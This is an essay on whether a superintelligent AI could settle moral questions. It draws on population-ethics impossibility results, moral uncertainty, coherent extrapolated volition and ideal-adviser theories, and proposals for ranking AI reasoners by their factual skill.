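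Repeated use of non-extreme priority implies that D is at least as good as E. Twenty people are much worse off in D than in E, but a thousand others have excellent lives instead of grade 3 ones. The full chain of comparisons implies that A is at least as good as E. But E has the same number of people as A, and all of them are better off, so by egalitarian dominance E is better than A. The five conditions therefore contradict one another.

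The proof shows that we must reject at least one of the conditions, or else the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive, but it does not show which. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, violates weak quality addition, since enough mediocre lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones. Average utilitarianism satisfies that condition but violates weak non-sadism, because adding a million mediocre lives can lower the average more than adding ten bad ones. A superintelligence could list every consistent combination of principles and work out what each implies, but it would still have to make a value judgement about which implication was least unacceptable.

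*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies a theorem by Arrhenius to the objectives that people might give an AI. According to its subtitle, an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function.

Further reasoning did expose a gap in the theorem, which depends on the assumption that a series of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Thornley illustrates the doubt with the philosopher Roger Crisp's story of a soul waiting to be born, which must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the mildly pleasant life of an oyster that can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that no length of oyster life would be as good as Haydn's. Someone who agrees can rank populations first by their total of higher goods, such as love, autonomy and meaning, and use lower goods, such as mild pleasure, only to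 break ties. That ranking meets all five conditions, because no series of slight losses removes a higher good.

Thornley then closed most of this gap by introducing risk. In his versions of the conditions, one person faces a slightly higher chance of a loss instead of a slight loss. Even the loss of a higher good can be divided into many small increases in probability, so ranking higher goods first no longer avoids the contradiction. These versions are also the ones that matter in practice because, as Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Population ethics under risk*, most public policy choices are made without certainty about the results.

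A superintelligence might well find a way out that philosophers have been too limited to see, if one exists. If none does, a moral realist can still say that one of the conditions is false, but no experiment could reveal which one, so the answer would be very hard to check. Someone who thinks that only our intuitions make a ranking correct may have to accept that there is no correct ranking, because the intuitions conflict.

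Letting the public decide raises a similar problem. Suppose a third of citizens rank long lives first, a mixed policy second and short lives third. Another third prefer the mixed policy, then short lives, then long ones. The rest prefer short lives, then long ones, then the mixed policy. Two-thirds of citizens therefore prefer long lives to the mixed policy, two-thirds prefer the mixed policy to short lives, and two-thirds prefer short lives to long ones.

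The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and making nobody a dictator. A ruler could avoid the theorem by also counting how strongly people feel, but would then need a way to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

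### Options that may not be comparable

Even someone with a single set of principles may be unable to rank two options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong. So neither career is better, and they are not equally good either. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

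The same reasoning may apply to the ageing treatment. Suppose that after long thought, neither a world with few people who live a thousand years nor a world with many people who live eighty years seems better. If the two worlds were equally good, adding one happy month to every long life would make the long-lived world better. But few people who were torn between the two worlds would judge the long-lived one better because of the extra month.

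Raz concluded that some options are incomparable. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that they can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a small difference in one respect should not make comparable people incomparable. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics can reply that many small differences may add up to a large one.

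Other philosophers think such cases are merely vague. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain. Leaving would be better if the journey were easy, and staying would be better if it were nearly hopeless. Between these extremes, Broome thinks, "better" has borderline cases, as "red" does among shades of orange.

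Broome once supported this view with the principle that if A is definitely not better than B, and it is unclear whether B is better than A, then B is better. He now accepts that the principle has counterexamples, including one from the philosopher Luke Elson. Elson prefers large countries for holidays but does not care how large they are. Ireland is definitely not better than France, so the principle implies that France is better if this is otherwise unclear. But France is only borderline large, so it remains unclear whether France is better. Broome now relies more on the fact that the case for leaving grows gradually as the journey gets easier. Vagueness explains this well, because as the journey gets easier, leaving counts as better on more of the ways to make "better" precise.

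Chang's strong reply, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, is that people can settle whether the actor Jason Statham is bald by choosing a cut-off, with nothing left to discover, but they can't settle how two careers compare in this way. If someone declares that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question is as open as before. The importance of careers doesn't fully explain this, since Chang finds the same thing when a teacher has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful.

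The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that comparisons between options can be imprecise in a way that would remain even if people knew all the facts. For at least some cases, he rejected the explanation that one option is better and people cannot tell.

If people are only ignorant of which world is better, a superintelligence might find out, but if the comparison is vague or the two worlds are on a par, there is no better one to find. The superintelligence might not be able to tell these cases apart, because in all of them it could think hard and fail to identify a better world. A long failure by a very capable reasoner would be some evidence that there was no better world to find, but the answer might still be beyond its reach.

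The ruler would also have to avoid making a series of reasonable choices that left everyone worse off. It might replace the long-lived world with the short-lived one, since neither is better, and later replace that with a long-lived world in which everyone is slightly less happy than in the original. Intelligence would help, because a ruler that remembered what it had given up could refuse a worse version of it.

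### Dividing confidence among moral theories

A ruler that cannot establish which moral theory is true might divide its confidence among several. Suppose it gives 90% credence to a theory on which policy A is better than policy B by 1 unit, and 10% to a theory on which B is better by k units. If it maximizes what philosophers call expected choiceworthiness, it compares 0.9 × 1 with 0.1 × k and chooses B whenever k is more than 9. But the two theories have no shared unit, so nothing in them determines k.

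*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of a policy that would quadruple the population and halve average welfare. Average utilitarians think it wrong to adopt the policy, and total utilitarians think it wrong not to. It is hard to say whose mistake would be worse.

The obvious way to compare average and total utilitarianism, counting a point of average welfare the same as a point of total welfare, works badly. Suppose a ruler of eight billion people with an average welfare of 50 is considering a policy that would lower the average by 25 points and raise the total by 400 billion. On this conversion, the ruler should adopt the policy even if they give total utilitarianism only a one in 10 billion chance of being correct. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that any other exchange rate seems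 arbitrary.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to set a common unit, one of which is to start from a value the theories share. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, we might naturally assume that they value a unit of welfare equally. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that this offers little help in comparing utilitarianism with Kantian ethics, which sorts actions into permissible and impermissible without giving them degrees.

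Another approach is to give every theory equal influence. Ted Lockhart suggested doing this by treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. His rule can make a choice between two options depend on a third that nobody wants. Suppose a ruler has 60% credence in a theory that scores A at 10 and B at 0, and 40% in one that scores A at 0 and B at 10. With both scales running from 0 to 1, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a third option, which the first theory scores at −90 and the second at 0. The first theory's scale must now include −90, so on that theory A still scores 1 but B scores 0.9. B then wins by 0.94 to 0.6, although the new option is bad on both theories.

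Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to equalize the variance of each theory's scores across all the options an agent might ever face, so that adding an option to today's list does not change the exchange rate between theories. But there are infinitely many possible options, and the variance depends on how much weight each one gets. Critics doubt there is a principled way to assign those weights.

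The choice of method can reverse a decision. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares a cautious policy with an ambitious one. The cautious policy gives a 90% chance of a pleasant but unspectacular utopia. The ambitious policy gives a 70% chance of a nearly ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of dystopia. The decision-maker considers three forms of utilitarianism equally likely to be true, but they disagree about whether there is a limit to how good or bad a future can be.

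| What the theories are assumed to share | Which policy comes out better |
|---|---|
| The gap in value between extinction and the best possible future | Cautious, by a wide margin |
| The variance of their scores | Cautious, narrowly |
| A unit of value, wherever two of the theories seem to agree | Ambitious, by a wide margin |

MacAskill rejects the method in the top row because of what it would have implied in the 1920s, when astronomers were learning that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who heard the news should have given theories with no upper limit on value less than a billionth of their previous weight in ordinary decisions. He finds the other two methods more plausible, but they recommend different policies.

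A ruler could try to do without a common unit by always following the theory it finds most credible. Gustafsson once defended this rule, called My Favourite Theory, but later found a serious problem with it. Suppose the ruler is evenly divided between two theories and expects to read a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%, though it does not yet know which. After reading the argument, it will choose between a one-sided policy, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both.

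My Favourite Theory always selects the one-sided policy. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the compromise is worth 4 on either theory, so the ruler could know in advance that its plan was worse. Gustafsson shows that the problem also affects other methods that avoid direct comparisons between theories, including variance normalization. The ruler has to accept either an exchange rate that looks arbitrary or a rule that can lead it to a plan that is worse on every theory it takes seriously.

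Some philosophers respond that what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident they are in it. On that view the ruler needs no exchange rate, but it also gets no advice on what to do while it remains unsure. The ruler might also be unsure about the methods, and then need another method for choosing among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Philip Trammell that, under fairly strong assumptions, working through these higher levels of doubt eventually leads to a consistent answer about which option is best.

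Intelligence could find the right exchange rate between moral theories only if there is one. Some philosophers say there isn't, since each theory defines only its own scale. Others think that all moral theories assign values on one universal scale. In that case there would be a right exchange rate, but it is unclear what evidence anyone could have for it, because two theories might rank every action the same way and differ only in how much is at stake. Intelligence is most likely to help where theories share common ground that people have overlooked.

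A superintelligence might also avoid much of the problem by becoming more confident in one theory, but that would not always be enough. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that maximizing expected choiceworthiness lets very unlikely theories control a decision if they place enough value on it. Suppose a superintelligence following this rule was 99.9% sure of one theory and gave the remaining 0.1% to a rival. It would still follow the rival whenever the rival's stakes were more than 999 times as large, on the exchange rate it had chosen for comparing the two theories.

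## Whether ideal reflection would reach a single answer

A ruler that cannot tell which moral theory is true could return to Bostrom's suggestion and predict what its subjects would conclude if they thought about the ageing treatment for long enough. This helps only if they would eventually settle on a conclusion, and it gives a single answer only if every reasonable way of reflecting would lead them to the same one.

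### How the procedure works

Philosophers describe ideal reflection in different ways, but most versions involve something like these steps:

1. Start from the moral judgements a person makes now.
2. Add information, and drop any judgement that depended on a factual error.
3. Look for judgements that contradict one another, and give up or weaken at least one of them.
4. Apply what is left to unfamiliar cases, and note any results that seem wrong.
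5. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose a citizen has dropped her objection to the life-extending treatment after learning that people with very long lives do not get bored. She also believes that extending lives always matters more than creating new ones. Then she imagines a version of the treatment that makes everyone infertile. Her principle implies that people should accept it, but she cannot accept that humanity should end with the present generation. She weakens the principle and then has to work out what the weaker one implies about births.

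The American philosopher John Rawls made this procedure famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He then adjusted principles and judgements to fit each other, and called the resulting state reflective equilibrium. Rawls asked whether there is only one such state, and whether it depends on the starting judgements or the course of reflection, but he thought it useless to speculate about the answers.

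Other philosophers have described the person who has finished reflecting rather than the steps of reflection. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine every situation vividly, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. On this definition, an act is neither right nor wrong if two ideal observers would react to it differently.

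Peter Railton's 1986 theory of what is good for a particular person replaces the observer with an adviser. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay, explains why this change was needed. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no wish to look. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want.

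### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned this idea into a proposal for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that a superintelligence should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions. He illustrates the conditions with a man called Fred:

- If he knew more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a better-informed Fred would ask for box B.
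- If he thought faster. With another week to think, Fred would find a simpler plan for getting what he wants.
- If he were more the person he wished he were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan.
- If he had grown up further together with other people. The AI should predict how Fred would develop in society, not alone in a padded cell.

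The AI would then look for wishes that many people's improved selves share. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky uses Rawls's terms to describe the aim as finding what has the most support among "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species."

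Yudkowsky did not assume that reflection would reach a single answer. He used "spread" for cases where a person's improved wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict each other. He thought that if there was too much of either, the AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing. He also thought that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, and that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect which one humanity reached. This did not trouble him much, as long as the result was a nice place to live.

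The same population may also produce different results depending on whether its members' values are extrapolated before or after looking for agreement. *CEV: Coherence versus Extrapolation* argues that people differ more in their ideals than in their everyday choices, so improving each person according to their own ideals first makes agreement harder to find. It suggests finding what people have in common now and extrapolating from that.

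### Three judgements and three endpoints

A small example shows how the endpoint can depend on the route. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man who makes three judgements (Carlsmith (2021), *On the limits of idealized values*), which can be given short names:

- Near: It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save an expensive suit.
- Far: It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
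- Same: There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Suppose that any two of three judgements are consistent, but all three together are not. A reasoner who accepts each judgement on meeting it, unless it contradicts those already accepted, will always reject whichever comes last.

| Judgements met first, in either order | Judgement rejected | Resulting view |
|---|---|---|
| Near and Far | Same | People must save the nearby child but not the distant one |
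| Near and Same | Far | People must save both |
| Far and Same | Near | People need not save either |

These differences also affect judgments about new cases. Suppose a country could share the ageing treatment with a distant one if its own citizens gave up some luxuries. Someone who rejected Same may think the citizens can keep their luxuries, while someone who rejected Far will probably think the country must share. Someone who rejected Near might think the citizens can keep their luxuries even if the people who needed the treatment lived next door.

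A superintelligence could easily reason through all six possible orders and compare the results, but it could not combine them by majority vote. Each judgement is kept in four of the six orders, so the vote would accept all three and bring back the contradiction.

It could avoid the effect of order by waiting until it had considered all three judgements and then rejecting the weakest. Suppose someone following this rule rates the strength of their convictions at 9 out of 10 for Near, 6 for Far and 7 for Same. They will reject Far whatever order they consider the judgements in. Someone with the same ratings except for a 5 for Same will reject Same instead. A third person, with the first person's ratings, will also reject Same if their rule is to give up a theoretical claim before a judgement about a particular case. So even without an effect of order, the endpoint can depend on the starting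 judgements and the rule for revising them.

Scientists can test rules for revising beliefs by seeing which lead to accurate predictions. Carlsmith considers using the same rules for values, such as preferring simple moral theories because simple scientific theories have often turned out to be true. But if nothing independent makes a moral theory true, it is unclear why the rules that work in physics should apply.

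If reflection has several possible endpoints, the implications depend on metaethics. For a moral realist, at most one of the three views in the table is right, and reflection is a fallible way of finding it. If idealized values make moral judgements correct, as Carlsmith assumes for most of his essay, nothing beyond the endpoints can show which is right. In that case, the ruler would have predicted three different conclusions without factual error and would still not know what to do.

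### Objections to ideal advisers

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that defining a person's good by their fully informed preferences is unworkable. One problem is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each moment of their life has a different fully informed version of them. The version based on them at 30 may disagree with the version based on them at 300.

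People may also have to live some lives to judge them, and living one life can change how they experience the next. Someone who has lived for a thousand years cannot discover what an eighty-year life is like for someone who has never known a longer one. The adviser could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may not show what it was like to live it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone might think they would be better off dead after severe brain damage.

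*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* offers a partial reply, based on a proposal by Bostrom. An AI could simulate many versions of a person, each with a different history, and let them vote and trade in a parliament. Nobody would need to live several lives and forget them, and versions that disagreed could still reach a decision. However, no member of the parliament could compare every life, and if most of the possible lives led to madness, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. The essay argues that these flaws matter less for an AI that only needs to approximate a person's values well than for a philosopher trying to define them.

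Commenters on the essay challenge Sobel's assumptions. One doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it, since a heroin addict may think heroin is wonderful. Another argues that an adviser who pitied the ordinary person would recommend raising them to the adviser's level, not killing them. These replies answer the objections about amnesia and death well, but they don't settle how to weigh the different versions of a person.

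The philosopher Connie Rosati questions why anyone should obey such an adviser. According to Norlin's 1995 review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati thinks that a person's good must connect with what they care about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains another part of Rosati's case. Full-information theories identify people with their current motivations, but people also ask what kind of person to become, and their ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies that the theories can count a person's ideals among their motivations. This seems right, but the theories then need a way to decide between an ideal and the desires it conflicts with.

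Carlsmith illustrates the problem of authority by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith cannot understand, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith would agree if he were enhanced in the same way, but he might also come to agree with a brainwasher. He therefore needs a way to tell insight from corruption, and he considers three.

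He could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they value. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but if facts alone cannot determine what people should want, knowing all the facts will not resolve a conflict between two basic values. He could instead choose the procedure he favours now, but that would make his present views about reflection immune from criticism, and he may not have a settled view. Or he could choose the procedure his ideal self would favour, but he needs a procedure to identify that self. Many procedures would also produce a self who approves of them. For example, a person brainwashed into valuing only paperclips may be grateful for the brainwashing.

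Adding more checks does not remove the difficulty. If ten copies of Carlsmith spent a thousand years verifying each step, a hundred copies, or the same ten given a billion years, might still find a mistake. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot simply discover their values by predicting an ideal self, and that at some point they have to choose which possible selves to trust. On this view, even a ruler that perfectly predicted its subjects' reflection would leave that choice to them.

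### How much agreement would be enough

Most ways of reflecting may still lead to roughly the same conclusions. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, he has good reason to reject it too, even if they disagree about what to do instead.

Yudkowsky suggested using this kind of agreement cautiously. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. In the same way, a ruler could avoid permanently ending births if many of its subjects' improved selves might regret it, even if it could not tell how many births they would want. (Yudkowsky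 later in the same essay became less sure that the first version of the AI should include such a rule.)

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people proceed in small steps, first removing urgent dangers and obvious sources of bad judgement, then letting their slightly wiser selves choose the next improvement. Carlsmith finds this reasonable. This approach avoids handing control to a galaxy-sized mind that people can't understand, but different series of small steps could still lead to different answers, even if each step is acceptable to the person taking it.

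The history of moral opinion gives some reason to expect more agreement. Over the last few centuries, people in many countries have come to reject slavery and accept democracy and women's rights. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) cites evidence from the World Values Survey that societies tend to shift from traditional to secular values as they industrialize, and then towards self-expression. If better education and reasoning caused these changes, a superintelligence might continue them.

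Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence. Modern people judge the past by modern values, so almost any history would look like progress to its latest generation. The changes might also have other causes. Liberal countries might have won by luck, industrial economies might reward liberal attitudes, or trade might encourage people to conform. None of these would necessarily continue once AI does most of the work.

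They also point out that progress looks less steady from some moral viewpoints. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the United States would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might therefore regard smaller families as an enormous loss. Much past progress also came from people demanding better treatment for themselves. Chickens and people who never come to exist cannot do this, so the ruler's question about births lacks this source of progress.

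Present agreement may be misleading too. Nearly everyone values health, partly because it helps with many other goals. People who agree on curing diseases may disagree once they have cured them and have to choose between, say, a life of pure bliss and one that fulfils many different desires. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together and each walk 10 metres in any direction will still be close, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. Realists dispute the comparison's assumption that nothing draws the walkers to the same destination.

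Derek Parfit hoped that rival moral theories would converge, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that the best versions of three of them support the same principles. Kantians, on his version, look for principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists look for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that everyone has strong enough impartial reasons to choose the rule consequentialists' principles, and that nobody could reasonably reject them. He compared the three groups to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

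If Parfit is right, centuries of disagreement concealed a good deal of common ground, and a superintelligence might find more. But people who agree that the best principles are those that make things go best can still disagree about what "best" means. One might prefer a few very long lives and another many shorter ones. Utilitarians who judge every act by its own consequences also reject the rules that Parfit's three groups agree on.

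### Would a whole society converge?

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought they would, and expected that even a dictator with good advice would probably discover what was valuable and pursue it.

The case for optimism is strongest if superintelligent advisers can do far more than philosophers have done. Bostrom has compared the most celebrated human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. This would expose factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning. But people could still give their advisers different starting points, or ask only for help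 with what they already believe, as politicians often do with their advisers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that shared and correct moral beliefs are more likely if moral realism is true, because there is then something for everyone to discover. They also expect the moral truth to seem strange, even alien, to most people, who might therefore avoid learning it or choose not to act on it.

Anti-realism makes it less likely that morality demands something people do not want, but also less likely that different people want the same thing. If what is good is just what someone now prefers, society cannot converge on everyone's preferences at once. If it is what they would prefer after reflection, the result depends on how they reflect. An anti-realist could call one method of reflection objectively correct, but that would bring back the kind of objective standard many anti-realists wanted to avoid.

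Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of how much people would have to agree on. Two anti-realists who both become classical utilitarians would want as much happiness as possible, but they would still have to decide which experiences count as happiness, how good each one is, and which kinds of brain or computer produce the best experiences most efficiently. Advanced technology would make a vast number of experiences possible, including many that no human has had. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why two people reflecting separately would choose the same ones.

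This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but how much it matters in practice depends on how many different futures would be nearly as good as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements could mean losing much of it. If the range is wide, people would not need to agree so precisely.

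They are more hopeful about compromise. If most people wanted an ordinary human paradise and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach. Each group might get almost everything it wanted. Compromise would be harder on one crowded planet, where one group's very long lives would take up room that another group wanted for births. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Arguments like these raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

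### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

Even a ruler that wanted only to respect its subjects' present values would have to apply them to situations nobody had faced before. Carlsmith described this as one of philosophy's main tasks in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). For example, a philosopher might define knowledge as a justified true belief, and then consider someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not seem to know the time. The philosopher has to revise either the definition or the judgement about the case.

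Moral concepts also have to be extended to new cases when circumstances change. People who ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may extend their existing principles in different ways, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way. Even where there isn't, people may care a great deal that an AI extends their principles as they would. He therefore asks whether AIs will do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Teaching this may resemble bringing someone up in a culture more than teaching mathematics.

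Carlsmith distinguishes between being able to do this kind of philosophy and being disposed to do it. He expects AIs to gain the ability by default, though perhaps later than people would like, because a system that outperforms humans at everything will also be better at predicting how they would extend their concepts. He worries more about whether it will use that ability. Moral views can't be checked against events the way forecasts can, and Carlsmith notes that agreement on a view would not show that it was right. He suggests training AIs on excellent examples of human reasoning, using other AIs to help evaluate the results, and studying how AIs change when they reflect under safe conditions.

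Carlsmith's confidence about ability is reasonable if people would extend a concept in roughly one way. If they would extend it in several ways, depending on what they read or whom they met, even a perfect predictor would find several human-like answers. Carlsmith accepts that different people may endorse different kinds of philosophy, and treats this as part of the question of whom an AI should serve. He also thinks AIs need not get everything exactly right, because one with a slightly unusual idea of honesty could still behave honestly in the cases that matter. But he is thinking of AIs that follow instructions and help people take the next few steps, and he rejects the goal of building one that people could trust to rule the universe.

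Manipulation is his main example of a concept that an AI would have to extend well. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is less clear when emotional persuasion is manipulative. A superintelligence could often predict that people would give one answer if it explained a question one way and the opposite answer if it explained it another way. Asking them which explanation they preferred might not help, because their reply could also depend on how it phrased that question.

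The same would be true of a ruler that asked its citizens to reflect on what they owe to people far away. They might agree to share the treatment if they first thought about the drowning child and the irrelevance of distance, but refuse if they first thought about their right to spend their own money. The ruler would know this in advance and would have to present the arguments in some order.

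## Whether skill with facts carries over to values

A ruler that could predict every conclusion its citizens might reach would still have to decide which ones to trust. One suggestion is that if it had proved the hardest theorems and made the best forecasts, perhaps people should trust its moral judgement too, even though nobody could check that judgement.

### The transfer argument

The transfer argument assumes that the ability to find truths in verifiable domains, such as mathematics and forecasting, is also the ability to find moral truths. If it is, a system with far more of that ability should be far better at ethics.

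In a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog defends a version of the view that skill with facts carries over to values, pointing out that philosophers have made progress on questions that no experiment could settle. Serious philosophers once accepted logical positivism, roughly the view that a statement is meaningless unless observation or logic could test it, but hardly any do now. AI developers can also aim directly for philosophical skill, which evolution never directly selected for. A superintelligence might lack some of the biases that distort human intuitions, such as the tendency to neglect a disaster's scale because people cannot picture large numbers.

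Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that AIs could in principle find the right moral answers, and thinks they will likely at least come closer to those answers than people do. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to be at least roughly as good as an extremely sharp human philosopher. But a group of such AIs might disagree as much as human philosophers do.

The argument that skill with facts carries over to values is weakest on starting assumptions. Training on questions with checkable answers could correct a system's factual assumptions and improve its reasoning without changing its moral premises.

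### Choosing the best reasoners

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to use the transfer argument, which Bentham's Bulldog calls arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophy. It has three steps:

1. Train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another prefers simple general principles.
2. Rank them by their results in mathematics, science, forecasting and other fields where people can check the answers.
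3. Ask the winners the moral questions that nobody can check, perhaps combining the answers of several.

Suppose the AI that prefers simple principles makes the best forecasts. On births, it recommends whatever maximises total welfare. An AI that gives more weight to particular cases rejects this because it finds some of the consequences appalling. Shulman's scheme favours the first AI, but the reason for its success might not apply to ethics. Simple theories often forecast well because complicated ones fit chance patterns in past data. If moral intuitions are imperfect evidence of independent moral facts, a theory that fits every intuition may likewise fit the mistaken ones, and simplicity would help. If there are no such facts, Carlsmith's doubt about borrowing rules from science applies.

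Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason about values may differ from the right way to reason about facts, and that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. In the comments on Forethought's site, a reader suggested adjusting for such differences instead of relying only on the ranking. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the test could include moral questions that people already feel sure how to answer. This would catch an AI that saw nothing wrong with torture. The reader objected that people would first need some standard for deciding which answers were right. For example, an examiner in a slaveholding society might have felt sure of some terrible answers.

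### What a correlation would predict

A simple model shows how much Shulman's scheme could achieve. Suppose each AI has a level of skill with facts and a level of skill with values, and the two have a correlation of r across all the candidates. If the relationship is linear, an AI that is z standard deviations above average on facts has an expected skill on values of

r × z standard deviations above average

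The table applies this to a winner that is three standard deviations above average on facts, assuming that both skills follow bell curves.

| Correlation between the skills (r) | Winner's expected skill on values | Chance that the winner is below average on values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 above average | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 above average | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 above average | 4% |

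Even a weak correlation between skill with facts and skill with values could be enough to make an extremely capable system a good judge of values. If the correlation is 0.1, a system 20 standard deviations above the human average on facts would be expected to be two standard deviations above average on values, which is better than about 98% of people. An optimist therefore needs to believe only that cleverer people tend to be slightly better judges of value, and that this tendency continues far beyond the human range.

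One reason skill with facts might not carry over to values is that the two might go together in people because a good upbringing and schooling improve both. Similarly, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but larger feet don't help them read. If developers raised an AI's factual skill by training it on millions of mathematics problems, they would improve that skill without affecting whatever links it to moral skill in people.

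People also share much that an AI may lack. Nearly all have felt pain and depended on others as children. Greater intelligence might help people apply the concern for others that these experiences produce, but be unable to create that concern. The benefit of intelligence could also level off. Perhaps people need enough intelligence to notice that their principles conflict, but gain little from having more.

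Studies could equally underestimate the correlation in humans. If researchers study only professional philosophers, who probably differ less in ability than people in general, they will find a weaker correlation than exists in the whole population. If the correlation were 0.5 in the population, it would be about 0.28 in a group whose factual skill varied half as much.

To measure r, someone has to score people or AIs on their values, which requires already knowing at least some of the right answers. The model also describes only how candidates compare with one another. If the average candidate gives no weight to people who do not yet exist, and this is a serious mistake, a candidate well above average might still give them far too little weight.

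### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a scheme in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their philosophical reasoning, without relying on scores in other fields. Developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at this than most philosophers. Those AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. This resembles scalable oversight, a family of methods for using AI to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

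The scheme depends on good philosophy being easier to recognize than to produce. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is outstanding, though few could have written it. In mathematics, checking a proof is far easier than finding one. One of the essay's readers doubts that philosophy is similar. People can see that an argument is clear and valid, but recognizing a true moral premise may be no easier than thinking of one.

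Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the gap between the work philosophers can grade and the work they can produce might close as competence grows. Suppose human philosophers can reliably grade work up to one unit better than their own, the AIs they select can grade work half a unit better than theirs, and the margin keeps halving with each generation. Then no generation of AIs would ever be more than two units better than human philosophers. Selection might also lead to either an ideal Kantian or an ideal utilitarian, if the two turn out to be equally good philosophers.

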